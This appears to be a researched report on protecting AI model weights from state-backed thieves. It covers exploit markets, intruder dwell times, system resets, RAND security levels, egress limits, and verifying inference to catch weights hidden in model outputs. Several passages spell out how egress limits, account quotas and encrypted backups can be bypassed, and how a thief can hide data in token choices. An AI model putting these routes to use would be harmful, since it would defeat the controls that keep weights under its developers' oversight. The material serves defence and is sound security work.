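Garfinkel and Dafoe ask how the balance changes as attacker and defender both invest more. In their simplest model of zero-days, a system has N flaws and both sides search for them at random. A flaw helps the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker ends up with A × (N − D)/N zero-days on average. The table applies this to a system with 100 flaws.

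| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days left to an equal attacker | Zero-days left to an attacker five times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 45 |
| 20 | 16 | 80 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At low levels of spending, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more spending by both helps the attacker. At higher levels, the defender has found most of the flaws, and the attacker has fewer left to exploit. The larger attacker does very well at first, but once it has found all 100 flaws, it gains nothing from further spending, while the defender still benefits from spending more. A smaller defender can therefore fully offset a larger attacker in this model, provided it finds nearly all the flaws.

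Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, the defender must be able to stop an attack at any one point by covering that point fully. Second, it must be able to cover every point if it spends enough. Third, the attacker must be able to find gaps when the defender spends less. Fourth, the attack as a whole must succeed at least partly if it succeeds at any point, and fail if it fails at all of them.

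Full coverage is the hardest condition to meet in ordinary software because programmers keep adding flaws, which the simple model leaves out. Most companies are probably near the top of the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so finding and fixing flaws barely reduces the attacker's supply. His conclusion holds in their model when spending is low. The defender does better if the two sides find more of the same flaws, as they might if both used the same automated tools.

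Hardening makes it more realistic to find every flaw. Suppose the company removes half the software, leaving 50 flaws, and still finds 20. The larger attacker then has 30 zero-days instead of 80. A small team is unlikely to find every flaw in a corporate network, but it might come close on a machine that does one job and runs very little code, which is another reason to concentrate on a few assets.

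### Evidence that attacks have become more expensive

Phone exploits have public prices, so they are the best place to look for a rise in attackers' costs. Breaking into a modern phone usually takes an exploit chain, a series of exploits that each get past one protection. Brokers advertise what they will pay for a chain and resell the ones they buy, mostly to governments.

In September 2015 the broker Zerodium offered $1 million for a way into iPhones running iOS 9, though Fortune (2015) could not say whether the contest was genuine or a publicity stunt. A year later Zerodium tripled its usual payment to $1.5 million (Reisinger, 2016, *How to Make $1.5 Million Hacking the iPhone and iPad*). By January 2019 it was offering $2 million for a "zero-click" exploit chain, which works without any action by the victim (Schneier on Security, *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*).

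Its rival Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for phone exploits in 2018, according to Vice's *Startup Offers $3 Million to Anyone Who Can Hack the iPhone*. 9to5Mac reported in April 2024 that Crowdfense was offering $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits. The maximum offer rose by about 15% a year between the two reports. Red Hot Cyber's *$20 million in zero-day exploits from broker Advanced Security Solutions* (2025) reports the highest recent figure, $20 million, offered by a new broker in the United Arab Emirates for a way to hack any phone by text message.

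These figures are offers, and few outsiders know what anyone actually pays. When the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised $20 million, CPO Magazine suggested that it might never have intended to pay close to that much. Advertised prices can also be lower than what brokers pay. According to SecurityWeek, Operation Zero's chief executive argued that competitors were paying more than their outdated price lists showed.

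Exploit prices also depend on supply and demand. In September 2019 Zerodium cut its offer for one-click iPhone exploit chains from $1.5 million to $1 million. Its founder explained in AppleInsider's *Exploit resellers report glut of iOS vulnerabilities* that many researchers had started working on iPhone exploits full time and flooded the market. Prices have clearly risen over a decade, and stronger protection is probably one of the main causes, but we can't tell from prices alone how much of the rise it explains.

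Many exploits rely on memory-safety flaws, which let an attacker make a program read or write memory it should not touch. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, known spyware chains against iPhones, Android phones and Windows all use such flaws, and an attacker who loses one can usually substitute another.

Memory Integrity Enforcement, introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, tries to stop that substitution. The operating system groups pieces of memory by purpose and gives small pieces secret tags. The chip allows access only to a request carrying the right tag. If a program writes past the end of its own piece, the next piece has a different tag, so the chip blocks the write. If the program tries to use a piece it has already given up, the chip blocks that too, because the system has changed the tag.

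Apple's attack team worked on the design from 2020 to 2025 and tried to rebuild earlier exploit chains against it. The team could not restore any of them, even after swapping in new flaws. Breaking one step often ruined a whole chain, because the attacker could not reuse most of the remaining parts. If this holds outside Apple's laboratory, attackers would have to spend more to build a chain and would often have to start again when one step is broken.

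Apple ran these tests on its own product. In May 2026, outside researchers at Calif reported an exploit that works on a Mac with the protection switched on. According to their account, quoted in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit*, they used two flaws and had help from the AI model Claude Mythos Preview to go from an ordinary user account to full control of the machine. The exploit requires an account on the Mac, so it is far from a remote attack on an iPhone, but it confirms that skilled people can exploit memory flaws on the protected hardware.

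Apple's Lockdown Mode is a simpler kind of hardening. Users who turn it on lose conveniences such as most message attachments and link previews, but attackers can no longer exploit flaws in the code behind those features. Charrier and colleagues recommend it but give no figures on how many attacks it stops.

Programmers can also avoid memory-safety flaws by using languages that prevent them, such as Apple's Swift. This helps most with new code, since rewriting old code is slow. Charrier and colleagues classed roughly 35% of the zero-days that attackers used in 2025 as memory corruption, so even perfect memory safety would have left nearly 60 of that year's 90. Those included faulty login checks, design errors and failures to check input for hidden commands.

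### Where attackers went instead

An attacker who finds one route too difficult can take another. Google counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023, so hardening has not made them rare. But the targets have changed. Browsers made up less than 10% of the 2025 total, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think browser hardening is working, although attackers may also have become better at hiding.

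Products made for businesses accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days, or 48%, the highest number and share so far. Of those 43, 21 were in security and networking products, which companies buy as protective layers. Fourteen zero-days affected edge devices, the firewalls, VPN gateways and routers between a network and the internet. The true number is probably higher, because these devices often lack monitoring software and an intruder can stay in them unnoticed for a long time.

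By itself, the change from 2024 to 2025 is weak evidence of displacement. Zero-days in business products rose from 36 to 43, but those in consumer products and operating systems also rose, from 42 to 47. Business products' share rose by only two percentage points, and the count covers only exploits that somebody discovered.

Attackers' methods are more convincing evidence. Modern browsers have a sandbox, which confines malicious code to a small part of the machine. In all the 2025 sandbox escapes that Charrier and colleagues examined, the attackers went through the operating system or the graphics hardware rather than exploiting a general flaw in the sandbox itself.

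Several exploit chains against phones used three or more flaws, which partly explains why the number of mobile zero-days rose from 9 to 15 in a year. A higher count can therefore mean that each break-in has become harder. On some Samsung phones, however, attackers could reach every photo and video through a single flaw in an image library, because the service that processed the images lacked the extra layer of a sandbox.

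Expensive protection on every engineer's phone therefore won't help an AI company much if it neglects a VPN gateway. Common flaws in such equipment include simple failures to check input, which presumably cost far less to find than a chain of exploits for a phone.

### Whether a higher price deters a state

Criminals need a profit. RAND puts a crime syndicate's budget for an operation at no more than $1 million, so a $5 million phone exploit chain is out of its reach. Criminals still use zero-days, though. Charrier and colleagues attributed nine to them in 2025, one fewer than the record. Criminals can recover the cost of an expensive exploit by using it on many victims at once. Even a $5 million exploit would cost only $100,000 per victim if it worked on 50 companies. In one case, extortionists exploited flaws in Oracle's business software weeks before a patch existed, then emailed executives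 at numerous organisations claiming to have stolen their data.

A state can weigh the price of the exploits it needs against the value of the target. Suppose stolen weights would save it $200 million in training costs and have no other value to it. A $20 million exploit is worth buying if it gives more than a 10% chance of success. If well-separated layers force the state to buy five such exploits, together they must give more than a 50% chance. One expensive layer is therefore unlikely to deter the state, but several might, unless the weights also have military or intelligence value to it far above $200 million.

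States often pay less than the market price, too. A Chinese law passed in 2021 requires companies operating in China to report software flaws to a government agency before patching or publishing them. State-sponsored hackers then receive the information, according to an Atlantic Council report cited by The World (2024). Charrier and colleagues also see signs that Chinese espionage groups increasingly share exploits. If ten groups share a $7 million exploit, the cost is $700,000 per group. One campaign in 2025 targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code, which would help the thieves find more flaws. These advantages may partly explain why Charrier and colleagues attributed at least ten zero-days to Chinese groups that year, twice as many as in 2024.

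Skilled people are harder for a state to obtain than money, and Slayton found that their labour was the main cost of Stuxnet for both attacker and defender. If stronger protection increases the time a team needs to build an exploit chain from three months to a year, the attacker has a quarter as many chains and must save them for the targets it cares about most. Bellovin argues in *The Economics of Cyberwar* that long-term operations against well-defended targets are especially expensive when there are many targets, which puts poorer attackers at a disadvantage.

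A company with a middling model may therefore drop off the list. One with the world's best weights will probably stay on it, but making each attempt more expensive still reduces the chance of theft. If the cost per attempt rises tenfold, an attacker who could afford 1,000 attempts can afford only 100. With seven independent layers, the chance of theft then falls from 20% to 2%. With the one-in-1,000 shared fault, it falls from 70% to 11%.

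## Finding and removing intruders sooner

Layers of defence help much less against an intruder who can stay inside unnoticed and keep working on the next layer. A small defender can partly offset a larger attacker's advantage by finding and removing intruders before they can finish the theft.

### A race between theft and detection

Suppose defenders have the same chance of finding an intruder on each day it spends inside. If they find half of all intruders within m days, they find half of the rest in the next m days, and so on. An operation that needs T days therefore finishes undetected with probability 2^(−T/m).

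| Median dwell time (m) | Theft takes 1 day | Theft takes 6 days | Theft takes 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 days | 99% | 97% | 71% |
| 14 days | 95% | 74% | 5% |
| 3 days | 79% | 25% | One in a million |

The first two medians, 122 days for espionage cases in 2025 and 14 days for all cases, are real figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Six days is a realistic length for a fast operation. Mandiant's red teams, who attack clients' networks as a test, typically reach their objectives in five to seven days, according to its *M-Trends 2024 Special Report* (2024).

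The attacker's chance of success depends only on the ratio of T to m. With a median of 122 days, a 60-day theft is likely to succeed. Cutting the median to 14 days makes success rare, but an attacker who can do the same work in six days still has a 74% chance. A larger service can gain some of that speed with more people and preparation. The defender can slow the theft, for example with egress limits, which cap how much data can leave the network in a given time.

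Faster detection works well against repeated intrusions. If ten separate intruders get in and each needs 60 days, the chance that at least one finishes is 41% when the median detection time is 14 days. Cutting the median to about eight days brings that chance back to 5%. The defender can therefore offset ten times as many intrusions by finding each one in a little over half the time, provided its analysts can keep up with the extra alerts.

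The assumption that an intruder has an equal chance of being detected each day doesn't fit the evidence well. With the 10-day median that Mandiant reported for 2023, it would mean that only about three intrusions in a million last longer than six months, but nearly 12% did. The most likely explanation is that the data mix noisy intruders, whom defenders find within days, with quiet ones who can last for years. A company that expects a state intruder should use the espionage median, and should assume that anyone who has already stayed hidden for months is good at hiding.

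### Mandiant's figures and their biases

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours that the firm's consultants spent in 2025 investigating targeted attacks. Intruders were present for a median of 14 days before they were detected, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. Companies found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%. Outsiders such as the police alerted them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the other 14%.

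Mandiant's 2024 report gives the figures for 2011 to 2023, and *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) adds those for 2024. The split for 2025 comes from a summary on longform.social, a weaker source.

| Year | Median days, all cases | Company found the intruder | Someone else told the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – |
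| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 26 |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 |

The last column doubles in 2024 at least partly because the counting changed. The column's earlier figures include ransom notes from the attackers, which Kutscher listed separately for 2024, with a median of five days.

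Ransomware also distorts the main column. A gang that encrypts a company's files wants the company to know quickly, so these cases have short dwell times even when the defenders have failed completely. In 2023 the median dwell time was five days for intrusions with ransomware and 13 for those without. Google Cloud's *Mandiant's M-Trends Report Reveals New Insights from Frontline Cyber Investigations* (2024) acknowledged that a rise in ransomware's share of cases, from 18% to 23%, had probably helped to lower that year's overall median. SecurityWeek pointed out that successful attacks were bringing the figure down. But defenders also improved, since the median without ransomware fell from 17 days to 13.

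The recent rise may be partly the same effect in reverse. According to longform.social, ransomware made up only 13% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025. Mandiant mainly attributes the rise to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. A rise can also be good news if defenders have started to find old intrusions they used to miss.

Mandiant can only count intrusions that somebody detected, which is the worst bias in its data for a company facing a state. If defenders never found 40 out of every 100 espionage intrusions, the median dwell time for all 100 would be the time that only one in six of the detected cases exceeds. That would be about 315 days if detected cases follow the race model with a median of 122 days. Nobody knows the real share of undetected cases, so 122 days is best read as a minimum.

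Mandiant's data also come only from its own clients. Trustwave (2017), a security company with different clients, reported a median detection time of 49 days for 2016, about half of Mandiant's 99. A company can't assume that either figure applies to its network, but it can measure its own detection time by hiring a red team to break in without telling the security staff.

### A backdoor that stayed for over a year

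Some intruders last much longer than 122 days. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign that used BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, against American organisations, most notably law firms and companies that sell software as an online service. The average dwell time in the BRICKSTORM cases that Mandiant investigated was 393 days. In the race model, that average corresponds to a median of about 272 days, which would give a 60-day theft an 86% chance of success.

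*BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), an analysis by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, reports that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used the malware and describes an attack on one victim. The hackers gained lasting access in April 2024 and installed the backdoor on a vCenter server, which administrators use to control a company's virtual machines. An intruder there can copy a virtual machine and extract passwords from the copy, or start hidden virtual machines. Monitoring software on the original machine may record nothing, because the intruder never logs in to that machine.

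According to CISA's account, quoted in Security Affairs' *BRICKSTORM backdoor exposed*, the hackers reached two domain controllers, which check employees' logins, and exported cryptographic keys from a sign-on server. They still had access on 3 September 2025, at least 16 months after they got in.

### Keeping logs and covering the blind spots

Many companies delete their logs after 90 days. If intrusions last 393 days on average and follow the race model, a company with 90 days of logs would still have a record of the intruder's entry in only 20% of cases. Keeping logs for one year, the minimum Mandiant recommends for administrative logs from network devices, would raise that to 60%, and three years would raise it to 94%. A company guarding valuable weights should probably keep its most important logs for about three years.

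When someone publishes the signs of a new backdoor, staff can search old logs for it. The logs also show how the intruder got in and what it touched. Without logs, the company may have to assume that it has lost everything. Skilled intruders wipe logs and alter the dates on files, so each machine should send its records immediately to a separate store, which should raise an alarm if a machine stops sending them.

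More records help only if they cover the places where intruders hide. Many virtualisation systems and most edge devices can't run monitoring software. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, explained that intruders on such devices can use built-in tools to copy passing traffic, including unencrypted passwords, without touching a server. He also estimated that attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before a patch came out, so prompt patching won't reliably keep them out.

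SANS, a security training organisation, recounts a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which intruders touched only one monitored machine during a three-hour attack. In another case, attackers launched ransomware from an unpatched webcam.

Suppose a company takes a median of 14 days to find an intruder who stays on monitored machines. If the intruder spends nine-tenths of the time on unmonitored machines instead, the median becomes 140 days. That is close to Mandiant's figure for espionage, although the match doesn't prove that unmonitored machines are the cause. To monitor these machines, a company can first scan for unlisted devices, then collect their logs and analyse their network traffic.

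Login systems need the same attention, because an intruder using a real employee's account may not need any malware. Mandiant warns that stolen session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in, often stay valid after the user logs out and let a thief skip the second login check. Warning signs include an account suddenly reading far more data than usual and a reset of login protection that the user didn't request.

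### Hunting for intruders and setting decoys

In threat hunting, staff look for intruders without waiting for an alarm. One method is to count how often each program, login or connection occurs across the company and examine the rarest. If 3,000 servers run the same maintenance tool and two of them also send data to an address that no other server contacts, a hunter starts with those two.

Suppose intruders have a median dwell time of 122 days, and defenders add a monthly hunt with a 50% chance of finding each one. The median falls to about 24 days, and the chance that a 60-day theft succeeds falls from 71% to 18%. This assumes that each hunt's chance of success is independent of the last. If the same method misses the same intruders every month, the second hunt adds nothing and the theft still succeeds 36% of the time. Hunters should therefore change their methods and search different places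 each time.

False alarms limit how much a small team can do. If administrators log in 10,000 times a day, one of those logins is the intruder's, and a detection rule wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, analysts get about 100 false alarms a day and at most one real one. On a hardened machine with 20 logins a day, the same rule would produce about one false alarm every five days. So hardening an asset also makes detection easier, and a small team can investigate every alarm there.

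Decoys also produce few false alarms. A decoy is a fake account, file or server that no employee has any reason to use, so almost any contact with it deserves investigation. Suppose a network has 20 real data stores and five decoys that look the same. An intruder who opens ten of the 25 at random has a 94% chance of opening at least one decoy, but the chance falls to 37% for an intruder who needs to open only two. An intruder who has read the administrators' notes may know which stores are fake, so the list of decoys should stay off the ordinary network.

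Defenders can also share what they find. CISA published an analysis of 11 BRICKSTORM samples from several victims, so other organisations could search for the same backdoor. If 50 victims each had a median detection time of 122 days, detected intruders independently and shared their findings immediately, the median time to the first detection would be about two and a half days. The real campaign lasted far longer, probably in part because its victims had the same gaps in monitoring. Still, sharing findings raises the risk of exposure for any attacker that reuses one tool against many targets.

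### How often to reset a system

A defender can also remove intruders it has never detected by regularly rebuilding machines from clean copies and replacing passwords and keys. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) uses a simple game to study how often to do this. An attacker and a defender compete for one system. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, but neither learns who held the system until it moves. Each player's score is the share of time it holds the system, minus a penalty for its moves.

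The costs are easiest to compare in days of control. If a break-in costs $3 million and the attacker values a day of access at $100,000, the break-in costs 30 days. Call this k1, and call the defender's cost of a reset k0. When both sides move at regular intervals from a random start, the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of schedules where neither side can gain by changing only its own. If k0 is less than k1, the defender resets every 2 × k1 days in this equilibrium, and the attacker holds the system for a fraction k0/(2 × k1) of the time.

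| Cost of a reset | Cost of a break-in | Defender resets every | Attacker breaks in every | Attacker's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 30 days | 60 days | 600 days | 5% |
| 3 days | 3 days | 6 days | 6 days | 50% |
| 30 days | 3 days | 600 days | 60 days | 95% |

Neither player's total budget appears in the formula. A small defender whose resets cost a tenth as much as the attacker's break-ins can hold the system 95% of the time, even against a much larger service. Size matters indirectly, because a service with a stock of zero-days pays less for each break-in. A state that values access very highly also has a low k1. If it valued each day of control at $1 million instead of $100,000, the $3 million break-in would cost the equivalent of only three days, and the defender would move from the first row of the table to the second.

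The defender can make break-ins not worth the effort by resetting a little more often. Suppose a break-in takes effort worth 30 days of control, and resets are 50 days apart. An attacker who doesn't know when the next reset will come breaks in halfway between resets on average, so it gets only 25 days of control and does better to give up. An attacker who knows the schedule can break in just after each reset and keep the system for nearly the full 50 days. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues show in *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* that the defender must then reset more often than every 30 days to drive the attacker out. If that is too expensive, the defender should at least reset at random intervals, unlike the common policy of changing passwords every 90 days.

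Making resets easier is therefore worth some engineering effort. Bowers and colleagues note that restoring a virtual machine from a clean copy takes a couple of minutes, whereas a physical machine needs a full wipe and reinstallation. They also suggest splitting a secret among several servers so that an attacker must breach them all. In their calculations for an attacker who learns the time of the last reset, the defender scores about 0.13 out of 1 when a break-in takes the same resources as a reset, and 0.75 when it takes four times as much.

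The right kind of reset depends on the intrusion. As van Dijk and colleagues explain, patching a machine doesn't recover it from an attacker who used a zero-day, but reinstalling its software does. Even then, the intruder may still be on the virtualisation system underneath or have a stolen key. *FlipThem* extends the game to several resources, which is closer to the situation of a company with many machines and accounts.

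FlipIt is also a better model of continuing espionage than of a single theft. An intruder reading a company's code every day loses access at each reset, but one who has already copied the weights no longer needs access. Resets prevent the theft only if they interrupt the copying. If copying the weights takes 60 days of unbroken access and the company rebuilds everything every 30 days, the thief has to break in again or find a way to preserve its progress through the rebuild.

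### Removing every foothold

Once defenders find an intruder, they must decide whether to act immediately. Deleting the first backdoor they see warns the intruder, who can then switch to one they haven't found. Van Dijk and colleagues observe that defenders therefore often hide what they know. But the theft may continue while they watch. If the intruder has already reached the weights, the company should cut the connection at once, even though it may miss something. If the intruder is still far from anything valuable, a few days of quiet investigation are probably worth the risk.

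Investigators are quite likely to miss something. If an intruder has five independent footholds and investigators have an 80% chance of finding each one, they will find all five only 33% of the time. With a 95% chance of finding each, they will find all five 77% of the time. A large service has the resources to install more footholds. Mandiant also reports that backdoors and hidden virtual machines on virtualisation systems routinely survive a standard clean-up.

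A thorough eviction goes roughly as follows:

1. Work from computers and accounts outside the company's normal network, since the intruder may be reading staff email.
2. Use the logs to trace every machine, account and key that the intruder touched. Save evidence from memory before restarting anything, because some backdoors on network devices exist only there.
3. Prepare clean replacements, then choose a time to cut all the intruder's connections together.
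4. Rebuild the affected machines, including edge devices and virtualisation systems, and replace passwords, keys and login sessions across the company. Stolen signing keys are especially urgent because a thief may be able to use them to forge logins.
5. Close the original way in, and hunt for the same intruder for several months afterwards.

This can halt much of a company's work for days. Ranking assets helps here too, because a company that keeps its weights on a small separate system can rebuild that system first and check it most carefully.

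### When faster detection doesn't help

A removed intruder may come back another way, already knowing the network. Suppose the first attempt needed 60 days, 40 of which were spent finding the weights and learning who could reach them. The second attempt would need only 20 days. With a median detection time of 14 days, the intruder's chance of finishing unseen would rise from 5% to 37%. Moving the weights, renaming systems and changing who has access would make the intruder repeat some of that work.

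Very quick thefts are harder to deal with, and criminals have already shown how little time defenders may get. In 2022, gangs that specialise in breaking in took a median of more than eight hours to hand their access to a second group, often one that deploys ransomware. By 2025, according to Mandiant, the median had fallen to 22 seconds, because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. State intruders have less reason to hurry, but they could prepare for months on devices that nobody monitors and then take what they want in an afternoon.

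If a theft takes an hour, 97% of attempts succeed even when the median time to find and remove an intruder is one day. To stop 95% of attempts, the defender would need to cut that median to 14 minutes, which would usually require software that blocks suspicious activity without waiting for a person. The defender could instead make the theft take longer, which is feasible for model weights but barely so for algorithmic insights.

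## Isolating model weights from state intruders

The size of model weights slows a thief only if something limits how fast data can leave the network. On an ordinary network, anyone who can read the weights can copy them as fast as the connection allows. Some copies are also kept outside guarded servers. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own machines and laptops.

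### What each security level requires

At SL2, RAND (2024) rules out copies on laptops but allows extra copies on internal servers. At SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders, employees can no longer make their own copies. The company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines used for nothing else. Copying them, for instance to set up a new data centre, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

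People who work with the weights every day also lose the ability to read them directly. RAND suggests three ways for them to work without it:

- **Approved functions.** Staff can send text to the model and get text back. For fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, they get two more functions: one passes numbers forward through the model and the other passes corrections back. The security team has to check that nobody can abuse a function by repeating it. One that returns a single weight looks harmless, but a short program could call it until it had returned them all.
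- **A capped server.** Staff can run any code they like next to the weights, but the results come out through a connection limited to, for example, 400 kilobytes an hour.
- **An isolated room.** Staff can do anything with the weights on machines that have no network connection and no working ports, and security staff make sure that no storage device enters or leaves.

RAND's higher levels move more of the protection from software into hardware and buildings.

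| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few managed locations | Isolated storage | A completely isolated network, except for production use |
| Ways to reach them | Software that makes copying hard | Specialised hardware on every external interface | Strictly limited connections |
| Limit on output | One of several options | Enforced by hardware | As SL4, with constant response times so that timing reveals nothing |
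| Encryption | In storage and in transit | Also while the model runs, where possible | As SL4, with no back-up way to recover a lost key |
| People on site | Guards or locks at all times | No personal devices near the weights | Supervision for everyone |
| Independent layers of security | 2 | 4 | 8 |

If an attacker beats any one layer 30% of the time, as in the earlier illustration, two layers let through 9% of attempts, four let through 0.8%, and eight let through about one in 15,000. But it would be hard to find eight layers that share no administrators, chips or suppliers.

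Cutting the number of people with access works well with two-person approval. Suppose a foreign service has a 0.1% chance of recruiting any given employee. If 1,000 employees can copy the weights, the service has a 63% chance of recruiting at least one of them. If only 20 can, the chance is 2%. If two of those 20 must approve every copy, the service has to recruit two people, and the chance falls to about one in 5,000. A patient service would concentrate on those 20. If that raised its chance of recruiting each of them to 1%, it would have an 18% chance of recruiting at least one and a 1.7% chance of recruiting at least two.

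These figures depend on the two approvals coming from two different people. An intruder who controls the company's login system might be able to fake both. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting the cryptographic key, so that neither person holds enough of it to act alone.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Narrow interfaces make it easier to decide how far to cut access, because a researcher who can only send prompts and read answers can't simply copy the weights.

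### How long the copying takes

The time needed to copy the weights is their size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. Two terabytes of weights is 16 trillion bits, which takes 44 hours to copy at 100 megabits a second and 185 days at 1 megabit a second. A company can impose the slower speed by limiting outbound traffic from the machines that hold the weights.

But a thief may not need all two terabytes. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and a copy that rounds each one to 4 bits is a quarter of the size and still performs decently. Part of a model may also be useful by itself. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size.

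| Speed of the connection | Full weights (2 TB) | 4-bit copy (0.5 TB) | RAND's tenfold discount (0.2 TB) | File of insights (1 MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 4 hours | Under 0.1 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 19 days | 8 seconds |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 571 years | 143 years | 57 years | 2.5 hours |

A thief's chance of escaping detection depends heavily on how much data they must copy. If defenders find half of all intruders within 14 days, a thief who needs 185 days has about one chance in 9,500 of finishing undetected, while one who needs 19 days has a 40% chance. If finding half takes 122 days, the median for espionage, the chances are 35% and 90%. A limit of 1 megabit a second therefore protects a two-terabyte model well only if the thief needs most of the file or the company is good at finding intruders.

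A company can set its limit on outgoing data by deciding how long a theft should take. If open models catch up in about four months, copying 0.2 terabytes of weights should take at least that long, so the limit should be about 150 kilobits a second. For a theft to take a full year, the limit would be about 50 kilobits a second.

Text takes up little space, so limits like these still allow a good deal of work. At six bytes a word, 1 megabit a second can send about 1,000 people 20 words of plain text a second each. A limit of 150 kilobits a second could serve about 160 people, which might be enough for a research team but not for a public service with millions of users. RAND's experts argued heatedly about egress limits. Some considered them incredibly useful and practical, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work, perhaps because they had different uses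 in mind.

An egress limit can fail even if the company sets it correctly. It has to apply to the total traffic leaving all the servers. If 100 servers each have their own limit of 1 megabit a second, an intruder who controls them all can send 100 megabits a second and finish copying the weights in 44 hours. The limit should also be enforced in hardware, because an intruder with an administrator's account could change a software setting.

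Personal quotas have a similar weakness, because an intruder can combine the quotas of many accounts. RAND suggests that approved researchers could each receive a gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts at most. For a one-terabyte model with the tenfold discount, one bribed researcher would need more than eight years to take the weights, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months.

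A thief can also get around the limit if an encrypted backup sits on an ordinary storage service. The thief can copy the backup at full speed and then needs to smuggle out only the key. A typical key is 256 bits, which even the slowest connection in the table can send in under a second. A company should therefore keep encrypted copies behind the same limit as the originals, or make sure that the keys never leave special hardware.

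Egress limits do very little to protect algorithmic insights. At a speed that would make copying out the full weights take half a year, a one-megabyte file leaves in eight seconds, and a limit strict enough to stop it would also stop normal work. RAND has a separate scale of five security levels for insights and a list of 44 ways to steal them.

### Hiding weights in a model's answers

A public service can't use a strict egress limit because its customers need the model's answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider a one-terabyte model whose servers send out 1,000 gigabytes a day, or about 93 megabits a second. An intruder who controls the servers could hide pieces of the weights in those answers and have an accomplice posing as a customer collect them. At that volume, the intruder could steal the whole model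 in about a day.

Simple output filters catch only careless thieves. A company can block answers that contain long strings of numbers, but a thief can turn the numbers into words. The company can also flag text to which a language model assigns a low probability, but a skilled thief can hide data in the word choices of ordinary-looking sentences.

Rinberg and colleagues use the fact that an honest server has very little freedom in choosing its words. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, then uses a random number to pick one. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who knows the model, the prompt and the seed can work out which tokens the server should have picked. Their method works roughly as follows:

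1. The server answers a customer using a known seed.
2. A separate, trusted machine receives the prompt and the answer and runs the same model on them. It can process a finished answer all at once, typically with three to ten times the throughput of writing one.
3. For each token, the trusted machine estimates how likely an honest server would have been to pick it.
4. It flags answers with tokens that an honest server would have been very unlikely to pick.

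The check can't be exact because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so an honest server occasionally picks a different token when two are almost tied. A thief can hide data in the choice between those tokens. Rinberg and colleagues measured how much data could be hidden this way in the output of four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, an undetected thief could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing information. That slows the theft at least 200-fold, from about one day to more than 200 days for the one-terabyte model.

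For a thief who wants to stay hidden, this has about the same effect as an egress limit of half a megabit a second, but customers notice no difference. It also has the same weakness, because RAND's tenfold discount reduces 200 days to 20. The method is therefore better at giving the company time to find the intruder than at making the theft pointless.

The false-alarm rate is less clear, because Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1% in their abstract but 0.01% in their list of contributions. A million checks would produce fewer than 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and about 100 at the second. The method also works only if the intruder doesn't control the machine that does the checking, and it doesn't help if the model reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour.

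Companies have another reason to adopt this check, because it also finds bugs that make a model give faulty answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) draws on statistical tests that stay reliable however often someone looks at the results, which would suit detecting a leak that builds up slowly.

### Encrypting weights while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or on their way between machines. To run the model, however, the chips need the actual numbers, and an intruder who controls the server can read them from memory. Confidential computing closes this gap by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't look into. The weights reach it in four steps:

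1. As the machine starts, its hardware records a digital fingerprint of the software it loads.
2. The hardware signs this record with a key that the manufacturer built in. This is called attestation.
3. A separate key server checks the signature, compares the record with the approved version and releases the decryption key only if they match.
4. The protected hardware decrypts the weights and runs the model. Even the server's administrator can't read that memory.

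Pattern Labs, a security research firm, and Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, have described how to use confidential computing to protect both customers' data and the model itself. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step for protecting weights, though in 2024 it was not yet ready for production. If it works, an intruder who breaks in and takes full control of the server's ordinary software still gets only encrypted data, which is of little value.

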